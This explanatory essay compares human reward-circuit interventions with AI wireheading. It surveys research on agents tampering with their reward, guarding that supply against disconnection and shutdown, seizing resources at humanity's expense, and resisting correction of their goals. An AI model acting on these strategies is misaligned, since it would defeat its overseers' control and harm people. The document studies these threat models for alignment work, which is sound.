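# What human reward-circuit interventions suggest about agents that can modify their own reward

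## Reward signals, reward circuits and the question asked of them

An agent that learns from reward has an internal reward signal, which strengthens some of its behaviour and weakens the rest. The signal is a number in a computer program and some pattern of brain activity in an animal. It normally depends on something outside the agent, such as a clean floor or a meal, but this dependence runs through code, wires or nerve cells, and an agent with enough skill and access could interfere with any of them. Alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether such an agent would direct the reward at something new, become idle, or keep the goals it had.

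People are the closest existing case to an agent that can modify its own reward. Surgeons have put electrodes into the human reward circuit for more than sixty years. This circuit is the set of brain regions and pathways that drive wanting, liking and learning from reward, and many of them use the chemical dopamine. Doctors prescribe drugs that act on the same circuit, and other people take drugs for that effect without a prescription. Many of the people who have had these electrodes or drugs can describe what they wanted before and what they want now.

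In redirection, the agent's reward comes to respond to something new, and the agent keeps acting but pursues new ends. A patient would have ordinary energy but might, for example, plan the week around gambling after never having cared for it. In a collapse into idleness, the agent takes the reward and does almost nothing else. A patient would press the button or take the dose and neglect meals, work and family. In goal preservation, the agent has access to its reward but keeps pursuing its earlier goals. A patient would be able to press the button or take the dose but would do so rarely, or would do so to get back to the life she had.

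Some cases are hard to classify. A person who spends the whole day raising money for heroin has dropped his old goals but is still active, so his case counts as redirection. A patient who keeps her goals while only her doctor can adjust the implant has not shown goal preservation, because she never had control of it. Someone who keeps their goals on a dose too weak to tempt anybody has not shown it either.

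### From an action to an update

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning built around reward, runs on a short loop. The agent acts, a number comes back, and an update makes the action more likely if the number was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The part about expectation came from animal psychology. Leon Kamin trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it, and the rats learned nothing about the newcomer. Psychologists call this blocking. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the line from such experiments to temporal-difference learning, the algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s. Its central quantity is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward expected before:

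δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and r is the reward it received in between. The values V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates of all the reward to come from each state. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. The result, δ (delta), is the prediction error. The agent corrects its old estimate by adding αδ to V(s), where the fraction α (alpha) is the learning rate.

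Suppose that a light comes on, a lever then slides within reach, and a press brings food worth 1. Early in training the light has a value of 0.25 and the lever 0.5, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1. When the lever appears, no food has arrived yet, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2, and the light's value rises to 0.27. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) gives the correct intuition, that a sudden jump in value means the estimate for the previous state was too low. The press then brings the food and ends the trial, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the lever's value rises to 0.55. After enough trials the lever has a value of 1 and the light 0.9, and δ is zero at both steps, so fully expected food no longer changes either value. If the food then fails to come after a press, δ is −1.

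Tampering with r has different consequences from tampering with δ. If r is raised from 1 to 10, the agent learns quickly until the lever's value reaches 10 and δ drops back to zero. If δ itself is held at 0.5, the lever's value climbs by 0.05 with every press, without limit. Some researchers explain addiction in roughly the second way, through unbounded prediction errors, though Dudhabhate and Costa note extensive debate about whether that is true. Both r and δ can be loosely described as quantities that strengthen behaviour, so they are easy to confuse when comparing a brain with a machine.

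### The reward circuit, and how far it matches the formula

The relevant dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, in the ventral tegmental area and the neighbouring substantia nigra. Those in the ventral tegmental area send their axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, forward to the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the forebrain that is central to reward and a common target for electrodes. The axons travel in the medial forebrain bundle, a thick tract that also carries many other axons, so current in the bundle excites more than dopamine neurons. Opioid systems overlap with these pathways. They consist of neurons that release the body's own morphine-like chemicals and the receptors those chemicals act on. Heroin acts on the same receptors, and one of its effects is to reduce the activity of cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons.

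In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the temporal-difference formula. Between 55 and 80% of the dopamine neurons behaved like δ, the formula's prediction error. They fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived. This correlation could be an accident, but later work tested whether dopamine firing causes learning. As Dudhabhate and Costa recount, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, in effect creating an artificial prediction error. The rats then learned about a cue they would normally have failed to learn about, because another cue already predicted the reward.

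The human evidence is thinner because researchers rarely record from single cells deep in a healthy person's brain, but surgery for Parkinson's disease allows such recordings in patients. *Electrophysiological evidence for functionally distinct neuronal populations in the human substantia nigra* describes earlier recordings from these patients in which some neurons fired in bursts after unexpected rewards. In *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals*, Davis, Perl and colleagues (2026) had neurosurgical patients play a bargaining game over how to split a sum. Neurons that were probably dopaminergic tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the prevailing norm, and did so more strongly when the opponent was a human avatar than when it was a computer one. So the human signal can respond to how fairly a stranger behaves, as well as to juice or money.

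Dopamine matches δ most clearly in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a pathway on which electrodes and drugs often act. Many dopamine neurons elsewhere do not behave like δ at all. Even in the accumbens, dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward that it fully predicts, whereas the simple formula gives a flat line. Modellers can account for this by letting value rise more and more steeply near the goal. Other results are harder to explain. Dopamine also supports learning when no reward is involved, which has led some researchers to keep the idea of a prediction error but extend it to features of the world other than value. And a 2026 mouse study, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that the amount learned from each reward is proportional to the time since the last one. Mice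 with few rewards and mice with many learned the same amount over the same period, which should not happen if each pairing of cue and reward produces a correction at a fixed rate.

Kent Berridge's objection, which bears most directly on what patients do, is that dopamine-related systems produce "wanting", a pull towards a reward that can be separate from the pleasure of having it (*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, 2018). In one experiment he cites, cocaine users worked for infusions too weak for them to feel, and chose them over salt water. On this reading dopamine drives behaviour immediately, whereas on the teaching-signal reading it changes later behaviour through learning. If stimulation creates an artificial teaching signal, a patient should change gradually, in ways that depend on what she was doing when the signal came, and the change should outlast the stimulation. An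 artificial pull should start and stop with the stimulation. Dopamine may well do both, in which case the timing of a change is a clue to which effect a doctor is seeing.

### What each intervention changes, and who sets the level

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) distinguishes between an artificial agent tampering with its reward signal, with the function that assigns reward to what it observes, and with the observations themselves. A cleaning robot could overwrite the reward number stored in its memory, rewrite the rule so that every room scores the maximum, or arrange never to see dirt. Medical treatments that raise the reward signal or alter what triggers it roughly correspond to the first two. The scheme leaves out treatments that don't change the signal but change how strongly the rest of the brain responds to it.

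Deep brain stimulation (DBS) is the best documented of these treatments and the hardest to classify. The surgeon passes an electrode through a hole in the skull to a target a few millimetres across, usually while the patient is awake. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (Lyons, 2011) describes the standard hardware as an electrode with four contacts at its tip, each 1.5 mm long, connected by a lead under the skin to a pulse generator below the collarbone. Clinicians program the generator from outside the body. The handbook chapter *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* (2026) gives typical settings of 130 to 180 pulses a second, each lasting 30 to 200 microseconds, at 1 to 6 volts.

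Doctors noticed early on that such a current often had the same effect as destroying the tissue, although one might expect it to make the target more active. Shea, Feigen and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of DBS*, explain that the pulses excite axons while often suppressing nearby cell bodies. In one computer model, neurons within 1.5 mm of the electrode sent output down their axons even though their cell bodies were suppressed, while at 2 mm only the suppression remained. According to the "informational lesion" hypothesis, slow pulses add to a neuron's own firing, but fast ones mask it, so the neuron's message is lost. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential synaptic depression mediates the therapeutic effect of deep brain stimulation*, studied the subthalamic nucleus, the usual target for Parkinson's disease. They found that stimulation activated incoming axons but reduced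 transmitter release, and that the excitatory transmitter fell more than the inhibitory one. The mechanism remains only partly understood and probably varies with the target.

Continuous DBS is therefore a poor imitation of a rewarded action. Its pulses arrive at the same rate whether the patient is working, eating or asleep, so they don't follow any particular act that the brain could strengthen. Self-stimulation, in which the subject triggers or adjusts the current, is much closer to pressing a lever for food, because the pulse follows the press. Two patients with electrodes in the same place could thus learn quite differently, depending on who controls the current.

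Dopamine drugs raise the same difficulty. Levodopa, the main treatment for Parkinson's disease, becomes dopamine in the brain, and dopamine agonists act directly on dopamine's receptors. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, an Alignment Forum post, classifies agonists as direct tampering with the reward signal. That label only partly fits, because a tablet works for hours rather than just in the second after an action, and receptors that a drug already occupies will plausibly register less of the dip in dopamine that follows a disappointment. The drug mainly changes how the patient responds to good and bad news, and over months those responses change what attracts the patient. Addictive drugs fit the label better. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after its release, and when someone smokes or injects it, the effect follows within seconds.

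Surgeons can also destroy brain tissue instead of stimulating it. In a capsulotomy, for instance, a surgeon destroys fibres that connect the frontal cortex with deeper regions, in the hope of weakening a compulsion. The lesion is permanent, whereas a doctor can adjust deep brain stimulation (DBS) or switch it off.

| Intervention | What it mainly changes | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulation | The signal, just after an act | The patient, within limits built into the device |
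| Continuous DBS | Traffic through the circuit, and so the response to signals | The doctor; some patients can adjust it within a set range |
| Dopamine drugs | Dopamine or its receptors, for hours; over time, the triggers | The doctor prescribes; the patient may take more or less |
| Addictive drugs | The signal, soon after an act | The user, as far as money and supply allow |
| Lesions | The pathway that carries the signal or the response | The surgeon, once |

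Doctors set DBS levels partly by trial and error. Shea and colleagues mention a case in which doctors kept the frequency at 135 pulses a second and varied the other settings to avoid nausea and clamminess. They also note that clinicians often take a visible emotional response as a sign that the treatment is working, although no evidence links that response to the outcome. Newer "closed-loop" devices read brain activity and adjust the current themselves, which takes the decision away from both doctor and patient.

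The theorists' question concerns an agent that controls its own reward. Among human interventions, only self-stimulation and addictive drugs come close to this, and they only let a person raise the reward signal. A person can't use them to choose which activities will feel rewarding, such as filing tax returns, but an artificial agent with write access to its own reward function could do the equivalent.

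### The word "wireheading"

Such tampering is usually called wireheading, a name that comes from fiction. In a 1969 novella, Larry Niven described a man found dead in a locked apartment with a transformer plugged into his skull, who had apparently starved while current ran into his brain's pleasure centre. The story had a basis in real experiments, published by James Olds and Peter Milner in 1954, in which rats pressed a lever to receive current to the brain. Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry still defines the word as artificial stimulation of the brain to experience pleasure, but extends it to cocaine, cigarettes and gambling as sources of "counterfeit utility". The entry includes the caveat that reward and pleasure may be distinct.

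In AI, the definition of wireheading does not involve pleasure. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use the word for an agent that manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. They treat this as one kind of reward hacking, which means exploiting a badly specified reward. The boundary is not sharp. *Defining AI wireheading* describes a system whose task is to raise air pressure. Rewriting its own reward counter is plainly wireheading, and so is building a small dome around every barometer and pumping in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but it would actually raise the pressure. Not every agent has a reward signal to take over, and Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the parallel with the rat is exact only for agents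 that learn from reward.

In all these uses, wireheading means raising one's own reward signal directly instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. "Meant" refers to a designer's intention when the agent is a machine, but it has no such clear reference for a brain, so a depressed patient whose doctor stimulates her accumbens is not cheating anyone. The definition also does not specify what the agent does once the signal is high. Wireheads in Niven's stories die of neglect, so readers who met the word there learned it as including a collapse into idleness.

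## The view that an agent will take over its reward and then either stop or guard the supply

The case for expecting wireheading is simplest for a reward-maximising agent, meaning one that ranks futures by the total reward signal it will receive in them, regardless of where the reward comes from. If such an agent can foresee and bring about a future in which it holds its own signal high, it will prefer that future to any in which it earns less reward by doing its intended task. People who hold this view mostly agree up to this point, but some expect the agent to do nothing more after that, while others expect it to work hard at keeping the signal high.

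### A task and a switch

Suppose a task gives the agent a reward of 1 per step, a switch gives it 10 per step, and the agent can't do the task and use the switch at the same time. With the discount factor at 0.9 again, a reward of r at every step is worth r × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = r/(1 − 0.9) = 10r, so the task is worth 10 and the switch is worth 100.

Moving the switch further away may not deter a patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.9, a switch five unrewarded steps away is worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59, compared with 10 for staying at work. The task becomes the better choice only when the switch is more than 21 unrewarded steps away. For an impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the task is worth 2 and the switch 20, but from five steps away the switch is worth only about 0.6, so the agent stays at work.

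All this assumes that the agent knows about the switch, can operate it, and ranks possible futures by the reward signal. The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes reject the last assumption, arguing that learning from reward need not make an agent want it. The formal work is mostly about what follows if that assumption holds.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) generalises the switch to a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable world consistent with its experience. The box sits between the agent and the world. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a small program, and the box runs the program on whatever the world sends back. At first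 the program changes nothing. But a reinforcement learner's input includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can choose a program that replaces this number with 1 and leaves the rest of the input alone.

The agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Ignoring the box is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if one generously supposes that a world without a box always pays the maximum. Using it is therefore better once

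P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that gets an average reward of 0.5 from its task will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure of it. One that gets 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. Giving an agent more reward for its task delays the takeover, but the delay ends as the agent grows more certain.

Ring and Orseau put three other agents through the same test. An agent whose goal is to observe some particular thing uses the box to fake the observation. An agent that scores a point for each correct prediction uses it to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible about its environment has no lasting use for the box, because its own program can't teach it anything about the outside world. The predictor and the goal-seeker lose sight of the outside world when they use the box, whereas the reward learner only has to change one number and can still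 see everything else. They compare the reward learner to a human drug user and note that, unlike the human, it can still reason and take in information.

### Reward tampering as a formal problem

The delusion box corrupts the agent's observations and leaves its reward function alone. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define both kinds of tampering formally. They write the reward that the agent observes at time t, and the reward that its designer intended, as

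R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t) and R*_t = R(S_t; Θ*)

S_t is the state of the world at time t. Θ_t (theta) stands for the reward function's actual settings at that time, and Θ* for the settings the designer intended. The agent tampers with the function when it changes Θ_t by breaking a condition the designer relied on, such as the agent leaving the reward code alone. It tampers with the input when it leaves the function unchanged but distorts the information the function receives about S_t.

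Everitt and colleagues use a causal diagram to find out whether an agent has a reason to do either. An event is an instrumental goal, a means to reward, if the agent can cause it and it raises the reward the agent observes. One route through the diagram runs from action to state to reward, as the designer intends. Another runs from action to Θ to reward and bypasses the task. Everitt and colleagues conclude only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, because the diagram can be used to rule out such goals but not to prove that they exist. For example, an agent has nothing to gain from tampering if its reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state.

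Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out wrong, giving +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. The user corrects it if the agent walks past. The agent can also flip the reward values itself by walking onto two tiles. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both values to +1 and then push both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, the intended reward function would give 1 − 2 = −1, and the altered one gives 3.

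This agent keeps working after it tampers, but for partly new ends. This redirection happens because the altered reward function still depends on the state of the world. Everitt and colleagues also imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. An agent's behavior after tampering therefore depends partly on which part of the reward process it managed to alter. An agent that can only change which objects give reward still has to collect them, while one that can set the final reward value or completely fake the evidence gains nothing more by continuing the task.

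### How an agent could discover the switch

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to suspect that a delusion box exists. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes how an agent might come to suspect this. Cohen and Hutter summarised their argument for The Decoder, and Cohen defended it at length in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

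"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" starts from a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the display, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. This set-up removes the problem of measuring goodness, but the agent can still explain its past rewards in two ways: they matched the number on the box, or they matched the number that the camera saw. These numbers have always been equal, so its past rewards fit both explanations. To test them, the agent holds a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it receives the number on the paper as its reward. This refutes the explanation that its designers were counting on, and from then on the agent tries to maximise the number that the camera sees.

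Cohen's argument rests on six assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up a little to learn something useful. It must not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box over the camera as the source of its reward. The experiment must not require it to give up much. There must be some way for the agent to gain lasting control of its reward, and it must be able to beat the people who try to prevent this.

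Some agents don't meet these assumptions. For a chess program, the theory that reward comes from winning is far simpler than one involving Earth, a computer and a result that someone could falsify, so the program has no reason to use moves to test which is true. An agent that values only its next five rewards may have to give up more reward to run the experiment than the result is worth. Cohen has also designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but he had to do so deliberately and doesn't expect ordinary progress to produce one by default.

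The assumption about bias looks the most open to dispute. One of Cohen's interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the "false" button. That theory is slightly more complicated, and it fits all the data. He agreed that enough such tricks might make the camera theory too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to find out.

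Cohen also defends the premise that capable agents would pursue reward. To do well, an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each, must work out early what raises the score in each game and then do it. It therefore has to treat some of its observations as evidence about what it should be trying to achieve, and in Cohen's view that is all that pursuing reward amounts to. This argument is persuasive for agents that must learn new goals as they work, but weaker for a system that has learned one task thoroughly and never needs to find out what the task is.

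### Stopping

Idleness seems to follow from the switch example. Once the agent is receiving a reward of 10 per step, its only alternative is a task with a reward of 1, so doing the task would reduce its reward by 9. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy reports that some researchers believe any system able to understand and change itself would "no longer be driven to do anything useful". They see this as more of a practical problem than a danger, since nobody would pay for such a machine.

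Whether the agent stops depends partly on whether its reward has a ceiling. In Ring and Orseau's model the reward can't exceed 1, so an agent that already receives 1 has nothing more to gain by acting, as long as nothing threatens the supply. Without a ceiling, the agent always has a larger number to aim for. Yampolskiy lists, among other dangers, a machine that converts the matter of the universe into memory to store an ever larger total.

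Yampolskiy gives a real example of a machine that stopped. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s, searched for discoveries in many fields and could revise its own rules and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its standards so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and it then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Eurisko became idle because it had made its goal easier, though, and not because it had found a switch that gave more reward than the old goal. Another case of tampering in the same program did not lead to idleness. One rule earned a very high rating just by looking for highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of their proposers.

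Turchin and a co-author extend the prediction to whole societies. As ways of stimulating the reward circuit become cheaper and stronger, people might stop working, having children and looking after their health. An AI that governed the world might also wirehead itself and halt, and the robots, transport and medical implants it controlled might halt too. But they think it very unlikely that reward stimulation alone would cause extinction, and they note that most people never try hard drugs, despite knowing about them and being able to get them.

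Turchin also corrects the animal evidence on which the idea of idleness largely rests. Yampolskiy writes that the rats in Olds and Milner's experiments lost all interest in food and water and died early. Turchin points out that Olds and Milner didn't observe any deaths from starvation, because they killed the rats for anatomical study. Aryeh Routtenberg's experiments in the 1960s did show rats neglecting food, but he measured only their weight loss, since he too needed them alive at the end. Drug experiments were deadlier. In 1976, Chris-Ellyn Johanson and colleagues gave monkeys almost unlimited access to stimulants, and most of those on cocaine or amphetamines died within five days. But three of the five monkeys on diethylpropion, another stimulant, survived to the end of the roughly month-long experiment, and one monkey that ate little at first was eating its normal amount by day 13.

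The idea of a species sinking into pleasure is also much older than the electrode experiments. Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg, in The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies* (2021), trace it to Victorian biologists. Ray Lankester studied a barnacle that attaches itself to a host and degenerates into a headless blob, and he wondered whether comfortable humans were degenerating too. In the 1930s, two decades before Olds implanted electrodes in rats, Olaf Stapledon was writing about civilisations brought down by pleasure-giving skullcaps. Moynihan and Sandberg are suspicious of the idea because it is so old, since a fear that keeps returning in new forms may be a preconception.

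### Guarding the supply

The switch in the example never fails, and no real switch is like that. Suppose instead that at every step there is a 10% chance of permanent disconnection, after which the agent receives nothing. The value V of being at the switch is the 10 it pays now plus the discounted chance of still being connected at the next step:

V = 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

This gives V = 10/0.19, or about 53, compared with 100 for the safe switch. Preventing disconnection is therefore worth up to 47, more than four times the value of the original task. The agent would give up as much as 4.7 of its 10 points at every step in exchange for perfect safety. By its own measure, it makes a mistake if it stays idle when it could reduce the risk.

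How much a guard is worth depends heavily on patience.

| Discount factor | Task | Safe switch | Switch with a 10% risk per step | Value of removing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 53 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 908 |

An impatient agent that finds itself at the switch loses little by ignoring the risk. A very patient one would rather go on working, because the unprotected switch is worth 92 and the task 100. It will seize its reward only when it can also secure it. Cohen makes the same point when interviewers ask why an agent wouldn't just overwrite a cell in its memory and stop there. He answers that people would notice and shut it down, so overwriting the cell without also securing the reward is a poor way to get reward for a long time. Such an agent could behave impeccably for years, and observers might mistake its patience for goal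 preservation.

Ring and Orseau reach a similar result with a mortal agent, one whose code the environment can rewrite. In the simple case they consider, the only possible change turns the agent into a "simpleton" that sets its own reward to 0 forever. The best reinforcement learner then receives a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it behaves identically to an agent whose sole aim is to keep its code intact. They present this as an argument about a special case and extend it to real agents only "under reasonable circumstances".

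Cohen and Hutter argue that asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans could still damage the camera after the agent has control of it, and that more energy can always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore want all the usable energy on Earth for a fortress around its camera, leaving people none to grow food. According to The Next Web, the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly conjectured that such an agent might devote its superhuman abilities to preventing disruption of its reward. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of Bostrom's account of malignant failures, describes a related failure called "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources to infrastructure at humanity's expense.

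Whether the agent ever stops guarding the supply depends on how much reward it gives up by guarding. With a discount factor of 0.9, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% raises the value of the switch from 53 to 92, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 99. All further protection is worth less than 1 point, so an agent that had to give up reward to get it would soon stop. Cohen's agent gives up no reward by protecting its supply. He says people feel that spending energy is bad, but it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent, and without it even reducing the chance of failure from one in a million to one in ten million is worthwhile. This argument works if the reward continues while the agent builds its defenses, as it would after a single change to a number in memory. But a rat that gets one pulse for each lever press has to stop pressing, and so give up reward, to do anything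 else.

An agent that is guarding its reward can also look idle. Ring and Orseau show that an agent whose goal is survival will stop exploring in some environments. If an unfamiliar action once caused its code to be temporarily deleted, the agent may never try that action again, even if the danger has since passed. It could settle into a narrow, cautious routine that an observer would find hard to tell from idleness.

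### What a person with a switch would do

Consider a person with a button that raises her reward signal far above anything in ordinary life. If the idleness prediction is right, she will press it as often as the device allows and let the battery run down, because charging it would interrupt the pressing. If the guarding prediction is right, she will charge the battery early, keep a spare, eat properly, and attend her clinic appointments. She will also hide how much she uses the device if she thinks the doctor would remove it. Her days would then be full of purposeful activity toward a new goal, which counts as redirection.

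A woman who guards her supply of brain stimulation may keep her job to pay for batteries and surgery. To find out whether she still cares about the job itself, one would have to guarantee her supply for life and see whether she resigned. Both predictions, that she will stop and that she will guard the supply, imply that she will lose interest in anything that neither raises the reward signal nor protects it. A person who had free access to a strongly rewarding button but spent her afternoons restoring an old boat would count against both.

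A patient also loses less from disconnection than the agent in the example does. When a doctor turns off the stimulator, she goes back to something like her former life, whereas the agent gets nothing. The better the life she returns to, the weaker her motive to guard the supply. If the agent could return to its task after disconnection, the risky switch would be worth 57, and removing the risk would be worth 43 instead of 47.

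The human cases in this literature mostly show compulsion or idleness. Yampolskiy cites Robert Heath's electrode experiments of the 1960s, as do Moynihan and Sandberg, while Everitt and colleagues and Turchin cite a patient of Russell Portenoy's who overused a stimulator for pain. Few human examples show guarding. Cohen and Hutter argue from the structure of the problem without citing any patient, and Moynihan and Sandberg expect a machine to differ from a human addict because its bliss need not cause a stupor. The closest example of active defence of a supply is Turchin's observation that people in withdrawal sometimes commit serious crimes for small amounts of money.

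Drugs are the most common human case on Yampolskiy's list, and they only partly fit the prediction of idleness. He counts caffeine and nicotine as wireheading alongside heroin, yet many people take caffeine to help them work. Turchin gives coffee as an example of "good wireheading". Yampolskiy also quotes an anonymous writer who thinks wireheads might be more active and productive than other people, because reward and motivation are closely linked. If stimulation increases the drive to act as well as the reward for acting, the calculation with the switch omits that added drive, which matters in a brain.

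## The view that an agent will protect the goals it already has

The switch beat the task by 100 to 10 because the agent was counting reward. For an agent that counts finished tasks, staying at work is still worth 10, but the switch is worth 0, because an agent at the switch never finishes another task. So it refuses the switch, and would still refuse if the switch gave 1,000 reward per step.

A current-goal agent ranks futures by the goals it has now, including futures in which it would have different goals. It may understand that its later self would be satisfied at the reward switch, but this gives it no reason to go there, because it doesn't rank futures by satisfaction.

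### Omohundro's argument and its condition

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) turned this reasoning into a general prediction. He argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, and the instruments it uses to measure them. Changing the rule changes everything the system does from then on, so hardly any mistake could be worse by its present standards. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of his 2008 lecture on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw this change would try to prevent it.

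Omohundro allows for some odd exceptions, which all arise because a utility function has to be stored physically. A system short of memory might delete a part of the function it never expects to use. It might add a desire for revenge and show it to an enemy as a deterrent, an idea he credits to Carl Shulman. And a system whose only goal was for its stored utility function to read zero would have to overwrite it.

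He does not list wireheading as an exception, but he thinks whether it happens depends on how the designer words the goal. A chess robot stores the number of games it has won in a memory register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can stop playing and increase the number directly, which would achieve nothing if its goal were to win games. His prediction therefore depends on the goal being about the world and not the agent's own scorekeeping.

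People may not meet this condition. Omohundro imagines chess machines that evolved without access to their own internals. While they were evolving, "win games" and "raise the counter" would have led to the same behaviour, so they could have evolved to pursue the counter. If such a machine later gained access to its internals, it would notice that it could raise the counter without playing chess. On this account, a patient with an electrode resembles an evolved machine that has just gained access to its counter, which makes people a hard test for goal preservation. Omohundro also thinks that most people recognise, at least intellectually, that pleasure is only a signal of what they want.

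### Three ways to judge a change of goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. Three years before the paper on reward tampering, they modelled an agent that at every step chooses an ordinary action and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. Utilities run from 0 to 1. They then compared three ways of calculating Q, the value of an action:

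Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1} + γV(π)]

Ignorant: Q = E[u_t + γV_t(π)]

Realistic: Q = E[u_t + γV_t(π_{t+1})]

E is the expected value. The agent's utility function is u_t now and u_{t+1} after the action. Its policy, or rule for choosing actions, is π now and π_{t+1} afterwards. V is the value of everything that follows, and the subscript on V_t means the agent scores all of it with its current utility function, u_t.

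| Agent | Whose goals score the future | Whose choices it forecasts | Attitude to rewriting its goals | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future self's | Either | In favour | It may come to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present self's | Its present self's | Indifferent | It may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present self's | Its future self's | Against, unless the change is harmless | It resists correction |

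Their example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and finds a bug that also lets it submit a command resetting its utility to 1 in every situation. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it then expects a utility of 1 at every step forever, the most that any agent in the model can get. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as before whatever it does to itself, so the command makes no difference to its calculation and it might or might not submit it. The realistic agent doesn't submit the command because it predicts that it would play worse chess if it were content with any position.

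Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself to run faster. An earlier proof, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and showed that even an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily will make only harmless changes.

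The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do to it, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches and changes that it makes itself, so somebody else could still rewrite it. Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they define performance by the same standard the agent uses to choose.

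A more important limit here is that the theorem covers changes to the utility function but not changes to the evidence the function receives. In the chess example, the agent's original utility is the reward it receives, so even the realistic agent might tamper with the chess program to make it give reward for lost games. The reward-maximising agent in the switch example can also satisfy the theorem, because it keeps reward as its goal when it takes the switch. A proof that agents protect their goals therefore doesn't settle whether they wirehead unless we also know what those goals are.

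Goal preservation can also cause problems. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct that function. If designers want the agent to learn its utility function gradually, it will prefer to stop learning and keep the one it has. It may also stop exploring, because exploration usually reduces utility in the short run.

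Hibbard gives a human example of realistic reasoning. He expects that methamphetamine addiction would stop him valuing his health and his relationship with his wife, and because he values them now, he chooses not to become an addict. He adds that this reasoning works only for an agent with an accurate model of the world, and that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

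Yampolskiy concluded that wireheading remains an unsolved problem in self-improving systems above a certain capability, though many people think such systems would choose not to wirehead. He notes that people strongly prefer changing the world to suit their values over changing their values to suit the world, but that something could modify this preference too.

### How much desire for reward is enough

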